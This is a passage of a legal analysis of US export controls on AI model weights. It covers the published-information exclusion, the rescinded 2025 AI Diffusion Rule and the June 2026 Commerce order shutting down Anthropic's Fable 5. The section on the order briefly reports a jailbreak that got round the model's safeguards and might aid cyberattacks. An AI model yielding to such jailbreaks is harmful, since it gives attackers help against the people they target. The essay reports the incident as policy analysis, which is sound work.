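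The 1996 text reflected each of the arguments. It defined fundamental research in words taken almost entirely from NSDD-189, and included applied research. It treated information as published once it was generally accessible to the interested public, which fits the practical argument. It also protected open conferences and university courses, which addressed the kind of objection the Justice Department had raised in 1981.

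In 2016, BIS redrafted the rules, keeping this structure but introducing today's tests. It added mathematics to the definition of fundamental research and dropped the explicit contrast with industrial development and production. Under the NSDD-189 wording, a company's commercial training run would have looked much like industrial development. The current text gives the company a somewhat better argument that the run is fundamental research, though BIS has not said that it intended this.

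### Arms exports, Wassenaar and sanctions

Other regimes have similar exclusions. The ITAR do not treat information in the "public domain" as technical data. The 1984 draft defined this as published information available at newsstands, bookshops and public libraries, or through subscriptions and the post. Today's ITAR keep that list and add other sources, such as patents and open conferences in the United States, but unlike the EAR, they do not mention posting on the internet. They also limit the exclusion for fundamental research to work at accredited American institutions of higher learning, so research at a company's laboratory would not qualify.

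The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries, including the United States, that agree on lists of military and dual-use items to control. Its lists exempt technology and most software in the public domain, which means, as in § 734.7, that they were made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Its exemption for "basic scientific research" is narrower than the American one because it leaves out work aimed primarily at a practical goal. If BIS began to control published weights, it would depart from its partners' common approach as well as its own. However, the arrangement is not legally binding, and members can impose stricter national controls.

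Sanctions law protects information by statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings with foreign countries in an emergency. Under the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president cannot use that power to stop trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order compares this protection with § 734.7 and traces both to First Amendment values. However, § 734.7 depends on whether the material is published, whereas the Treasury asks whether it is informational and already exists.

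### Could BIS change the exclusion by itself?

BIS could probably end the exclusion for published information by amending its regulations, unless the Constitution or a statute prevented it. In Part 734, BIS describes how far it has exercised its authority over exports, and expressly notes that the part does not define how far that authority extends. The exclusion therefore seems to be a choice BIS made about how to use its authority.

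As introduced, the bill that became ECRA excluded published information and fundamental research from its definition of "technology", according to the National Law Review. If that definition became law, BIS could not treat published weights as controlled technology, regardless of what it wrote in Part 734. But the enacted law may not include that definition, and the protection it clearly does include is narrower.

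The protection for published information comes from the Berman Amendment. The U.S. Code bars the Commerce Department from using ECRA's emerging-technology power to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. ECRA also has a more general limit of this kind in § 4813(b). The Harvard Law Review essay is therefore too quick to call the amendment a limit that the EAR lack. This already has some practical importance, because Commerce cited its emerging-technology power when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users. One company that sued over the order argues that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

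That argument faces two difficulties. Congress had in mind works that people read or watch, such as books and films, and a file of weights does not fit easily among them. The National Law Review also notes that the amendment does not protect materials that are "otherwise controlled" for export. If BIS placed published weights on its control list for national-security reasons, it could argue that the listing removed them from the amendment's protection. A court might reject this circular argument, but the amendment is not a secure replacement for § 734.7.

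### How well do the reasons fit model weights?

The practical argument fits model weights best. Once people in several countries have copies of a model, BIS cannot recall it, just as it could not recall an issue of a journal, and a licence requirement would mainly burden those who obey it. This supports leaving already released weights alone, but it does not show that a developer should be free to release them in the first place without permission.

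The scientific argument fits model weights less well. Outside researchers can test a model they have downloaded and find faults that its developer missed, which is the kind of criticism the Corson panel valued. But the panel's confidence rested on the difficulty of turning a published result into a working product. Making a chip from a paper on semiconductor physics took skilled people, a factory and often years. A weights file is a working product, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it on the day they download it. A foreign laboratory still has to learn for itself how to train the next model, but the file removes much of the delay on which security by accomplishment depended.

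Under the panel's own tests, a blanket rule for all weights would be hard to defend, but a restriction on one exceptional model might not be. AI meets several of the tests, since it develops rapidly, moves quickly into use and has both military and civilian applications. Whether a particular model would give a rival a significant military benefit depends on what it can do. The last test requires that the United States or equally careful allies be the only source, so a model fails it whenever a comparable one is available elsewhere. The panel was writing about universities, and would have put any such restriction in a research contract, which the government doesn't have with a company spending its own money.

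The constitutional argument is the least certain to apply to model weights. A developer that posts weights for everyone resembles the lecturer more than Edler Industries, since it has no arrangement with a foreign recipient. But the Justice Department was worried about people explaining things to other people, whereas most users download weights to run them. The government has relied on that difference before. A 1996 executive order on encryption, reprinted in the U.S. Code, justified controls by the software's "functional capacity" and not by any "informational value". That reasoning is stronger for weights, because programmers can read source code but hardly anyone can read a model's numbers. Still, some researchers study those numbers to learn how models work, so weights have informational value too, though few people download them for that purpose.

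## Why did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule leave out open weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on how to treat model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country, but it did not control open models. The legal reason was that published weights were already outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS did not change that. BIS also gave policy reasons, mainly that open models were weaker than closed ones and that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Those reasons depended on the state of AI in early 2025, and some are now less convincing than others.

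### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS worried about what someone could do with a stolen model. Officials across the government expected advanced models to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers build in safeguards against such uses, but the safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. Weights are easy to copy, so one theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. To train its own model, the group would need thousands of advanced chips and months of computing time, and the rule restricted the chips too.

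The new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS based the threshold on training computation because, for a given model design, more computation generally improves performance. It left out models below the threshold because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones, so a control would have achieved little. It expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

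Technical notes to the entry explain how to count training operations. A simple network with N parameters uses about 6N operations on each piece of training data, with 2N to produce an output and 4N to work out how to correct the parameters, so training on D pieces takes about 6ND operations. By that formula, a language model that used a trillion parameters on every token (a word or part of a word) would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

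The notes also covered training one model on another's output. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data and, unless the other model's weights were public, the operations spent training that model. Training on an open model's output therefore used less of a developer's allowance than training on a closed model's output.

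The licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies, but an exception removed most of the burden for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive covered weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if they kept the weights in a facility that met strict security standards. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, companies had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, limit how fast data could leave through each connection, and have no windows in the server areas.

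A company headquartered anywhere else, such as India or Brazil, needed a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. BIS said it would presume approval for destinations on the allied list.

BIS made two concessions that kept the control from disrupting everyday work. The deemed-export requirement did not apply to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, so an Indian engineer at such a company in San Francisco could have gone on working with the weights. The rule also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. That matched an older BIS position that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on its American server, as long as they cannot download it. The law firm Wiley describes this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

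### Closed models trained abroad

A control on American weights alone would have let foreign developers train an equally powerful model on American-designed chips and send it anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore wrote a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), which treated a cluster of training computers as a factory and the weights as its product. The weights were subject to the EAR if the cluster contained certain advanced chips that were subject to the EAR and the model met the terms of 4E091.

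If a French company had trained a closed model in France on chips made in Taiwan with American technology, that technology would have given BIS authority over the chips and therefore over the model's weights. The company would have needed an American licence to send its own model from France to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. Fine-tuning the model later on ordinary computers would not have removed this requirement, because BIS had anticipated that step.

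If the same company had published its model, the new rule would not have applied, whatever chips the company had used. The rule applied only to weights covered by 4E091, which excluded published weights.

BIS was concerned that the American subsidiary of a foreign company could rent computers from a cloud provider in the United States, train a powerful model and send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign and to ask whether it planned to export the model. If a provider did not ask and the customer exported the weights without a licence, the provider risked being found to have aided the violation.

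### BIS's stated reasons

BIS's first explanation for leaving out open models was its "general practice" of requiring no licence for them. The legal position is stronger than a practice, which an agency can drop whenever it likes, because § 734.7 puts published weights outside the regulations until the regulations are amended. The only authority BIS cited for the practice was a 2024 policy report by another part of the Commerce Department. That report made recommendations about open models and did not record BIS's licensing decisions.

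Later in the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave substantive reasons for leaving out open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of open models had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had unpublished methods for getting more out of the same amount.

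BIS also thought open weights had considerable benefits. Small research groups could use them to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation applications, that required expertise the big developers lacked. Governments and independent researchers could look for dangers themselves. BIS said that only the developer, those who had negotiated with the developer or a company deploying the model, and thieves could use a closed model's weights.

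These arguments are hard to reconcile with the case for controlling closed weights. BIS wanted to license closed weights because a single leak could spread them worldwide, nobody could then recover them, and bad actors could remove the safeguards. Deliberately publishing weights has the same consequences. The different treatment therefore makes sense only if open models were less dangerous than the closed models that 4E091 covered, or if openness brought benefits that outweighed the danger. BIS asserted both without measuring the danger or the benefits.

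### The NTIA report behind the judgment

The report BIS cited was *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Dual-use foundation models are powerful general-purpose models that could also threaten security.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* assessed *marginal* risks and benefits, meaning those that exist only because the weights are widely available, in areas including public safety and geopolitics. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, the open model adds little risk. NTIA said that nobody could easily predict from the evidence then available what open models would be able to do. Even with perfect predictions,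 it thought, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult".

FedScoop, a government technology news site, quoted the resulting conclusion that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

Given that uncertainty, NTIA recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect and evaluate evidence and act if the evidence warranted it, possibly by limiting access to some models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* described this as preserving the option to restrict "certain classes of model weights in the future". An NTIA fact sheet (2024) said the government should refrain from restricting open weights "for currently available systems".

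Monitoring is a sensible response to thin evidence if someone is doing it. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and made building that capacity a large part of its recommendation. NTIA also acknowledged that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases. BIS could therefore reasonably rely on the report in January 2025, about six months after NTIA published it, but the report is weak support for any view about the open models that came later.

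### Note 1: private versions of open models

Privately fine-tuned versions of an open model are unpublished, so without a special provision 4E091 would have applied to any whose total training reached 10^26 operations. Note 1 to the entry exempted models derived from published ones if the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

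The binding figure for the fixed amount is the regulation's 2.5 × 10^25, although the Bureau of Industry and Security gave it as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule. The regulation's figure is also more natural, because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

The 25 per cent in Note 2 is a share of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever model the company started from. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, describes it a little loosely as 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

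A lawyer could argue for another reading, because the entry's second technical note defines "operations" in general. But that definition only explains how to count operations, and doesn't give a total from which to calculate 25 per cent. BIS could also have referred to the starting model, as it did in its guidelines for approved data centres, which limited some fine-tuning to 25 per cent of the training operations "of the original AI model".

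The allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations was generous. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 29 days to use it up. A bank adapting an open model to its own documents would use far less.

A model that exceeded the allowance was still not controlled if its total training compute was below the entry's threshold. For example, a company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 exceeded the fixed amount, but the total of 7 × 10^25 was below the threshold.

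### Note 2: how an open release could free closed models

Note 2 removed closed models from 4E091 if they took fewer operations to train than it would take to match the best published model. The rule based this number on the most efficient published training methods and measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of AI models.

When BIS issued the rule, Note 2 probably exempted no models, because the best open models were below the 10^26 threshold. But suppose a company then published a much stronger model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The rule would then treat four closed models that 4E091 had covered as follows.

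| Closed model | Training operations | Compared with the new open model | Still under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | Weaker | No |
| B | 2.5 × 10^26 | Stronger, because of secret methods | No |
| C | 4 × 10^26 | Weaker, because of inefficient training | Yes |
| D | 6 × 10^26 | Stronger | Yes |

The regulation treats models B and C differently from the way BIS said it would. BIS said it would free closed models that were "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which would mean A and C. But Note 2 compares the number of operations, which frees A and B. The difference matters because BIS believed that closed developers had better methods. A developer with good secret methods could have a model that beat every open one and still needed no licence.

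The open release would also raise the allowance for private fine-tuning from 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the new threshold. If somebody later published a model that took 8 × 10^26 operations to match, C and D would become exempt from the controls too. The threshold could rise but was not supposed to fall when training methods improved, so a developer whose model had become exempt could count on it staying exempt.

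Note 2 did not require the open model to be American, and the definition of "published" in § 734.7 does not depend on who published something or where. A Chinese company that released a strong open model could therefore have removed 4E091's licence requirement from weaker closed models in California, even for exports to China. Other controls on particular users and uses would still have applied.

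BIS exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open ones because it reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse AI would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It also wanted to spare developers of closed models a pointless burden. This reasoning is persuasive for general ability but less so for specialised models, since an aggregate of common benchmarks can hide a particular strength. A closed model with unusual skill in biology might have fallen below the threshold while being more useful to a weapons maker than any open model.

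A developer also had to estimate how much computation an efficient competitor would need to match somebody else's model. For this, it could rely on guidance from BIS or any technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

### What the law already excluded, and what BIS chose

Published weights would have been outside 4E091 even without Note 1, because a control-list entry cannot cover anything that Part 734 excludes from the regulations. Note 1 reflected this by opening with "In accordance with § 734.7".

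In the other provisions, BIS chose not to use authority it had. Private fine-tunes are unpublished, as are closed models weaker than an open one, so BIS could have controlled both. ArentFox Schiff explained the treatment of open models and their derivatives together, saying that published technology is not subject to the EAR. That is correct for the published weights, but it does not explain why private versions were exempt.

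BIS also protected publication in its guidelines for approved data centres abroad. To receive large numbers of advanced chips, these centres had to accept conditions on security, on their customers and on what they trained. The guidelines ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", reproduced by AGORA, under which none of the conditions would prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights, data or code. BIS presumably specified "intentional" so that a careless data centre couldn't describe a leak as a publication. BIS could instead have tried to add a condition against publishing powerful models.

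The largest choice was to leave § 734.7, which defines "published", unchanged. BIS was already amending Part 734 to add the rule on foreign-trained weights, so it could have proposed a new definition in the same document. Its language suggests that it thought it had the power to require a license for publishing weights. It wrote that it and other agencies were "not today imposing controls on open-weight models", and it weighed the benefits of letting developers publish them "without a license". It would have had little reason to weigh those benefits if it believed the Constitution or a statute barred it from requiring one. Still, BIS did not explicitly claim this power, and a few words in an explanatory text are weak evidence on such a large question.

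### How the reasons look in late 2026

The absence of open models trained with more than 10^26 operations could only be a temporary reason for leaving out open weights. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of training several times each year. A developer that started at 3 × 10^25 operations and quadrupled its training every year would pass the threshold in less than eleven months. Outsiders may not know when that happens, because developers often don't publish their training figures, and BIS referred only to models "known" to be above the threshold. At best, the absence of such models meant that a control on open weights would have had little effect in January 2025.

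BIS's comparison between open and closed models has held up. In late 2026, the best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months. But both have improved, and because that gap is shorter than the nearly two years since BIS wrote the rule, anyone can now download models stronger than every closed model on sale at that time. These open models are probably as capable as the generation that BIS expected to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

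If BIS was right about that generation, the public now has open access to the kind of model for which BIS wanted a worldwide licence requirement; if not, its case for controlling closed weights at 10^26 operations was weaker than it seemed. Either way, it is no longer enough to say that open models lag behind closed ones. The lag still matters to a government mainly concerned with staying ahead of rivals, since its own companies and agencies can use something better. It matters much less for weapons that a small group could make with a model of fixed ability, because the open model is just as useful to that group when a better one exists elsewhere.

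Independent researchers can still examine open models and small companies can still build on them, so the benefits that BIS listed remain and will probably grow as the models improve. But the risks also grow as models become more capable, and BIS gave no method for weighing them against the benefits. It promised to keep monitoring, without naming a capability or an event that would change its mind. The judgment that openness was worth it "for now" may still be correct, but the 2025 rule isn't much evidence for it because BIS was judging weaker models.

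The exclusion in § 734.7 does not depend on how powerful a model is, so it has not become outdated in the same way. A developer that publishes weights today relies on the definition of "published", and would still rely on it even if none of BIS's policy reasons applied any longer.

### The end of the rule

Exporters were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, and with some of its security standards in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

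The dispute had little to do with open weights. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies about the rule's effects, which included worldwide licensing for advanced chips and limits on how many chips most countries could buy.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. Its text, including 4E091, remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Under that text, an American company that sent the weights of a large closed model to Brazil might still have needed a licence, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters were unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, particularly those that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

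The Bureau of Industry and Security finally removed the rule in November 2026, with effect from 19 November, in the regulation that also restricted remote access to advanced chips. The bureau confirmed in that regulation that it had never enforced the rule. A few chip provisions survived, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for companies that manufacture them. The regulation removed the entry for model weights, along with Notes 1 and 2, so an open release no longer changes the licensing of closed models.

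The repeal changed nothing for weights that are already public. A company in Shanghai could download an American open model without a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule, while the rule was on the books, and after BIS removed it.

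## Can a developer escape control by publishing?

A developer that publishes its weights takes them outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and no current rule makes it ask permission first. In principle, then, a company facing a licence requirement could end it by giving its model away:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to export closed weights.
2. Publishing the weights ends BIS's jurisdiction over them, so the requirement lapses.
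3. The developer needs no licence to publish.
4. The developer therefore decides whether the control applies.

Under the current regulations, a developer can mostly escape control by publishing its model's weights, but this is little use to a company that makes its money selling access to the model. It also works only if BIS doesn't change the regulations before the developer publishes. The government first enforced export controls against an AI model in June 2026, and the company, Anthropic, responded by switching the model off.

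### Licensing one company by letter

The first step does not require the control list to name model weights, which no entry has done since November 2026. BIS can instead tell one company, in an *is-informed letter*, that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction, even if the item normally needs none. Rozenshtein notes that a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a regulation, and that BIS had already used letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

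Few people need to agree before BIS sends a company a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that letters don't necessarily go through the same process (S&P Global, 2026). At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

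A letter can restrict only items covered by the regulation it relies on. The letter to Anthropic relied on § 744.22(b), which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a power over items "subject to the EAR". BIS can use this power when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so a developer that received such a letter the day after an open release would not need a licence for those weights. It would still have to obey the letter for anything it had not published, such as its training code or a private version of the model.

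### Could BIS stop a planned release?

Weights are usually subject to the EAR before release, unless they come from fundamental research, so a letter can bind the developer. The letter could certainly stop the developer from sending an advance copy to a partner in Taiwan, but it is less clear whether it could stop the developer from posting the weights for everyone.

Suppose a developer in Seattle receives a letter on Monday and plans to release its model on Friday. It uploads the weights to a server in Virginia, which is not an export. On Friday it opens the page to the public, and a minute later somebody in Shanghai downloads the file. The weights are already published, so the file is outside the EAR, and the developer has never exported anything the letter covers. BIS's 2016 guidance supports this reading, because it treats technology as outside the regulations if the transaction itself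 makes it public.

BIS could reply that the release and the export are one act, and that the weights already needed a licence when the developer decided to publish them. This argument has some appeal if the company published only to defeat the letter. But § 734.7 has no test of motive. Its condition about restrictions concerns what people may do with the material once they have it, and a letter to the developer doesn't limit that. When BIS has wanted to keep authority over files posted online, as with certain encryption software and gun files, it has written an exception into § 734.7. BIS had never used a letter against any AI model before June 2026, so the argument is untested.

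The June letter's second legal basis was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows *interim controls* on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Because this power comes from a statute and § 734.7 is only a regulation, it may offer a way round § 734.7, but using it raises other legal problems. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the same section requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Congress also barred Commerce from using this power on the informational materials that sanctions law protects, which might include published weights. And an agency normally has to follow its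 own regulations until it amends them, so an interim control that ignored § 734.7 would be open to legal challenge.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, the control list's category for items not yet permanently classified. BIS could quickly cover a whole class of closed models this way, and every developer would at least know which models were controlled. The entry would not apply to published models, because no list entry can cover what Part 734 excludes.

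The dependable method is to amend § 734.7, and BIS could do that quickly with an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency has answered public comments. BIS used one in November 2026 to restrict remote access to chips. A developer that announces an open release months ahead gives BIS time to write one. The third step of the argument is therefore true today, but BIS could make it false at short notice unless the Constitution prevents such an amendment.

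In practice, a BIS letter of doubtful legality might also be enough to stop a developer from publishing. If the developer posts its weights anyway and a court later sides with the agency, it can't take the weights back and may face criminal penalties, so most companies would probably sue before publishing.

### Laws that still apply after publication

Publication removes the weights from the EAR but leaves other restrictions on the people who work with them. Under § 744.6, Americans need a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme fine-tune a published model is providing such support, even though the programme could freely download the model itself. The developer that published the model faces much less legal risk, since it has no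 dealings with the programme and probably doesn't know of it.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) names the arms export rules and the emergency powers behind sanctions as other sources of authority that may be relevant. The arms rules are unlikely to cover a general-purpose chatbot, but they might cover a model that a defence contractor had trained on controlled missile designs, if the weights amounted to technical data about the missile. Posting such a model online would be riskier under the arms rules than under the EAR, because the arms rules don't list the internet among the ways information enters the public domain.

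Sanctions depend on who the customer is. A published file is at least arguably protected as informational material, but running the model for a customer is a service. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access might therefore have to turn away a sanctioned Russian bank, even though the bank could download the same model. The essay adds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so singling out one developer overnight would be harder.

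All of these laws apply only when a particular weapon, customer or kind of help is involved, so they don't give the government a general power to require a license for downloading an ordinary model.

### What publishing costs

A company like Anthropic earns money because nobody else can offer its model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers pay $8 per million tokens they send to that model and $40 per million it generates. A customer that sends 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back pays $1,600. If Anthropic published the weights, any cloud company with enough chips could sell the same service for less, because it would have no training costs to recover.

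A developer could try to limit its losses from publishing with a licence that lets anyone download and share the weights but forbids selling access to them. The weights would probably still count as published, because the licence restricts use but leaves people free to pass on the file. However, the ban on selling access would be hard to enforce against hosting companies all over the world.

The loss is also permanent, even if the licence requirement is short. The June order lasted 18 days. A company that published its best model on the second day would have given up much of its future revenue to avoid about two and a half weeks without sales. Nobody knew then how long the order would last, although an official had told Axios that the models might need to stay locked down for only a few weeks.

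Publishing would also have removed the safeguards that the dispute was about. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it combined restrictions built around the model with monitoring to detect attacks, and kept customer data for 30 days to study those attacks. It cannot monitor copies that other people run.

Developers that earn their money some other way lose much less by publishing to escape control. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that people use to run models and is a leading American developer of open-weight ones. A university also gives up little by publishing, as does a company whose model is too far behind its rivals' to sell. But these are the developers most likely to publish even without the threat of a licence requirement from BIS. Under the 2025 rule, a closed developer might not have had to give anything away,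 since Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 could remove its model from control once somebody else published a strong enough one.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Claude Mythos 5, only days before the government acted. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon had found a *jailbreak* in Fable 5, meaning a way round its safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. (Kessler later declined to confirm a similar report to Congress, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".)

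The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that this prompted the letter. Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

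The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restrictions applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why they were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

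Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening. It first failed at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

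The government could get the models withdrawn in an evening, after they had been on sale to a very large public for days, only because Anthropic held the weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, the same letter would have arrived too late to matter.

### Did the order fit the law?

The legal authorities that Commerce cited fit its order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the order also covered people outside that group, such as a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

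The order could affect ordinary users only if access to a model is an export. The industry had long relied on BIS's position that access is not an export. Mayer Brown traces that position to three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on the agency's website when Commerce sent the letter. If BIS had changed its position, the change would affect not just Anthropic but any company that sells AI services abroad or employs foreign engineers to maintain them.

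Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with dangerous answers, such as working attack code, and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That reading fits the definition of technology more easily. But the Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the models and never identified any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Answers the model has not yet written are also, at most, potential access to technology, which is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on a factual claim that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disputed.

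The House members asked whether the same capability existed in other public models, "including open weight models, that remain unrestricted". If it did, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a downloaded model, and under § 734.7 BIS could not require a license for the download.

### Was § 734.7 a way out for Anthropic?

The Harvard Law Review essay mistakenly says that § 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" for Fable 5 because the section excludes software that has been widely disseminated. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them could get the weights.

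A better argument starts from the assumption behind Commerce's order, that a foreigner who uses the model receives its technology. If that is true, every other customer receives it too, and § 734.7 lists a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy as a form of publication. If it is false, there was no export to license. Either way, the order fails for Fable 5. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which had a restricted release.

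Commerce could answer that technology might leak to users in fragments, as the worry about distillation supposes, without any user being able to obtain the whole or pass it on. That is a fair reply on the meaning of "published", but it makes the claim that each exchange was an export look even weaker. In any case, the publication argument helps only with access, because the weights on Anthropic's servers were unpublished and subject to the EAR throughout.

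Anthropic could have posted the weights after the letter came, which on a literal reading of § 734.7 would have removed them from BIS's jurisdiction. But the company would have been relying on an untested argument under threat of prosecution, and giving up its most valuable product even if the argument succeeded. It complied instead, while saying the order was a misunderstanding. It also said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

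### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party. Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order's terms shut them out. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA.

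The government withdrew the licence requirement in stages, before any ruling. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fable 5 stayed offline. A second letter on 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that access was back on 1 July.

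According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic promised in return to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Commerce's AI laboratory also tested the new safety filter. The government got much of what it wanted from the letter without ever having to defend its legal basis.

Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether access is an export, whether § 744.22 can support a worldwide order or whether a model is informational material. BIS can make the same claims again. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

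OpenAI came under pressure without receiving a letter. At the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Steptoe puts the number at about 20 organisations for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models. OpenAI said it did not think this sort of process should become the long-term default.

### The August 2026 review framework

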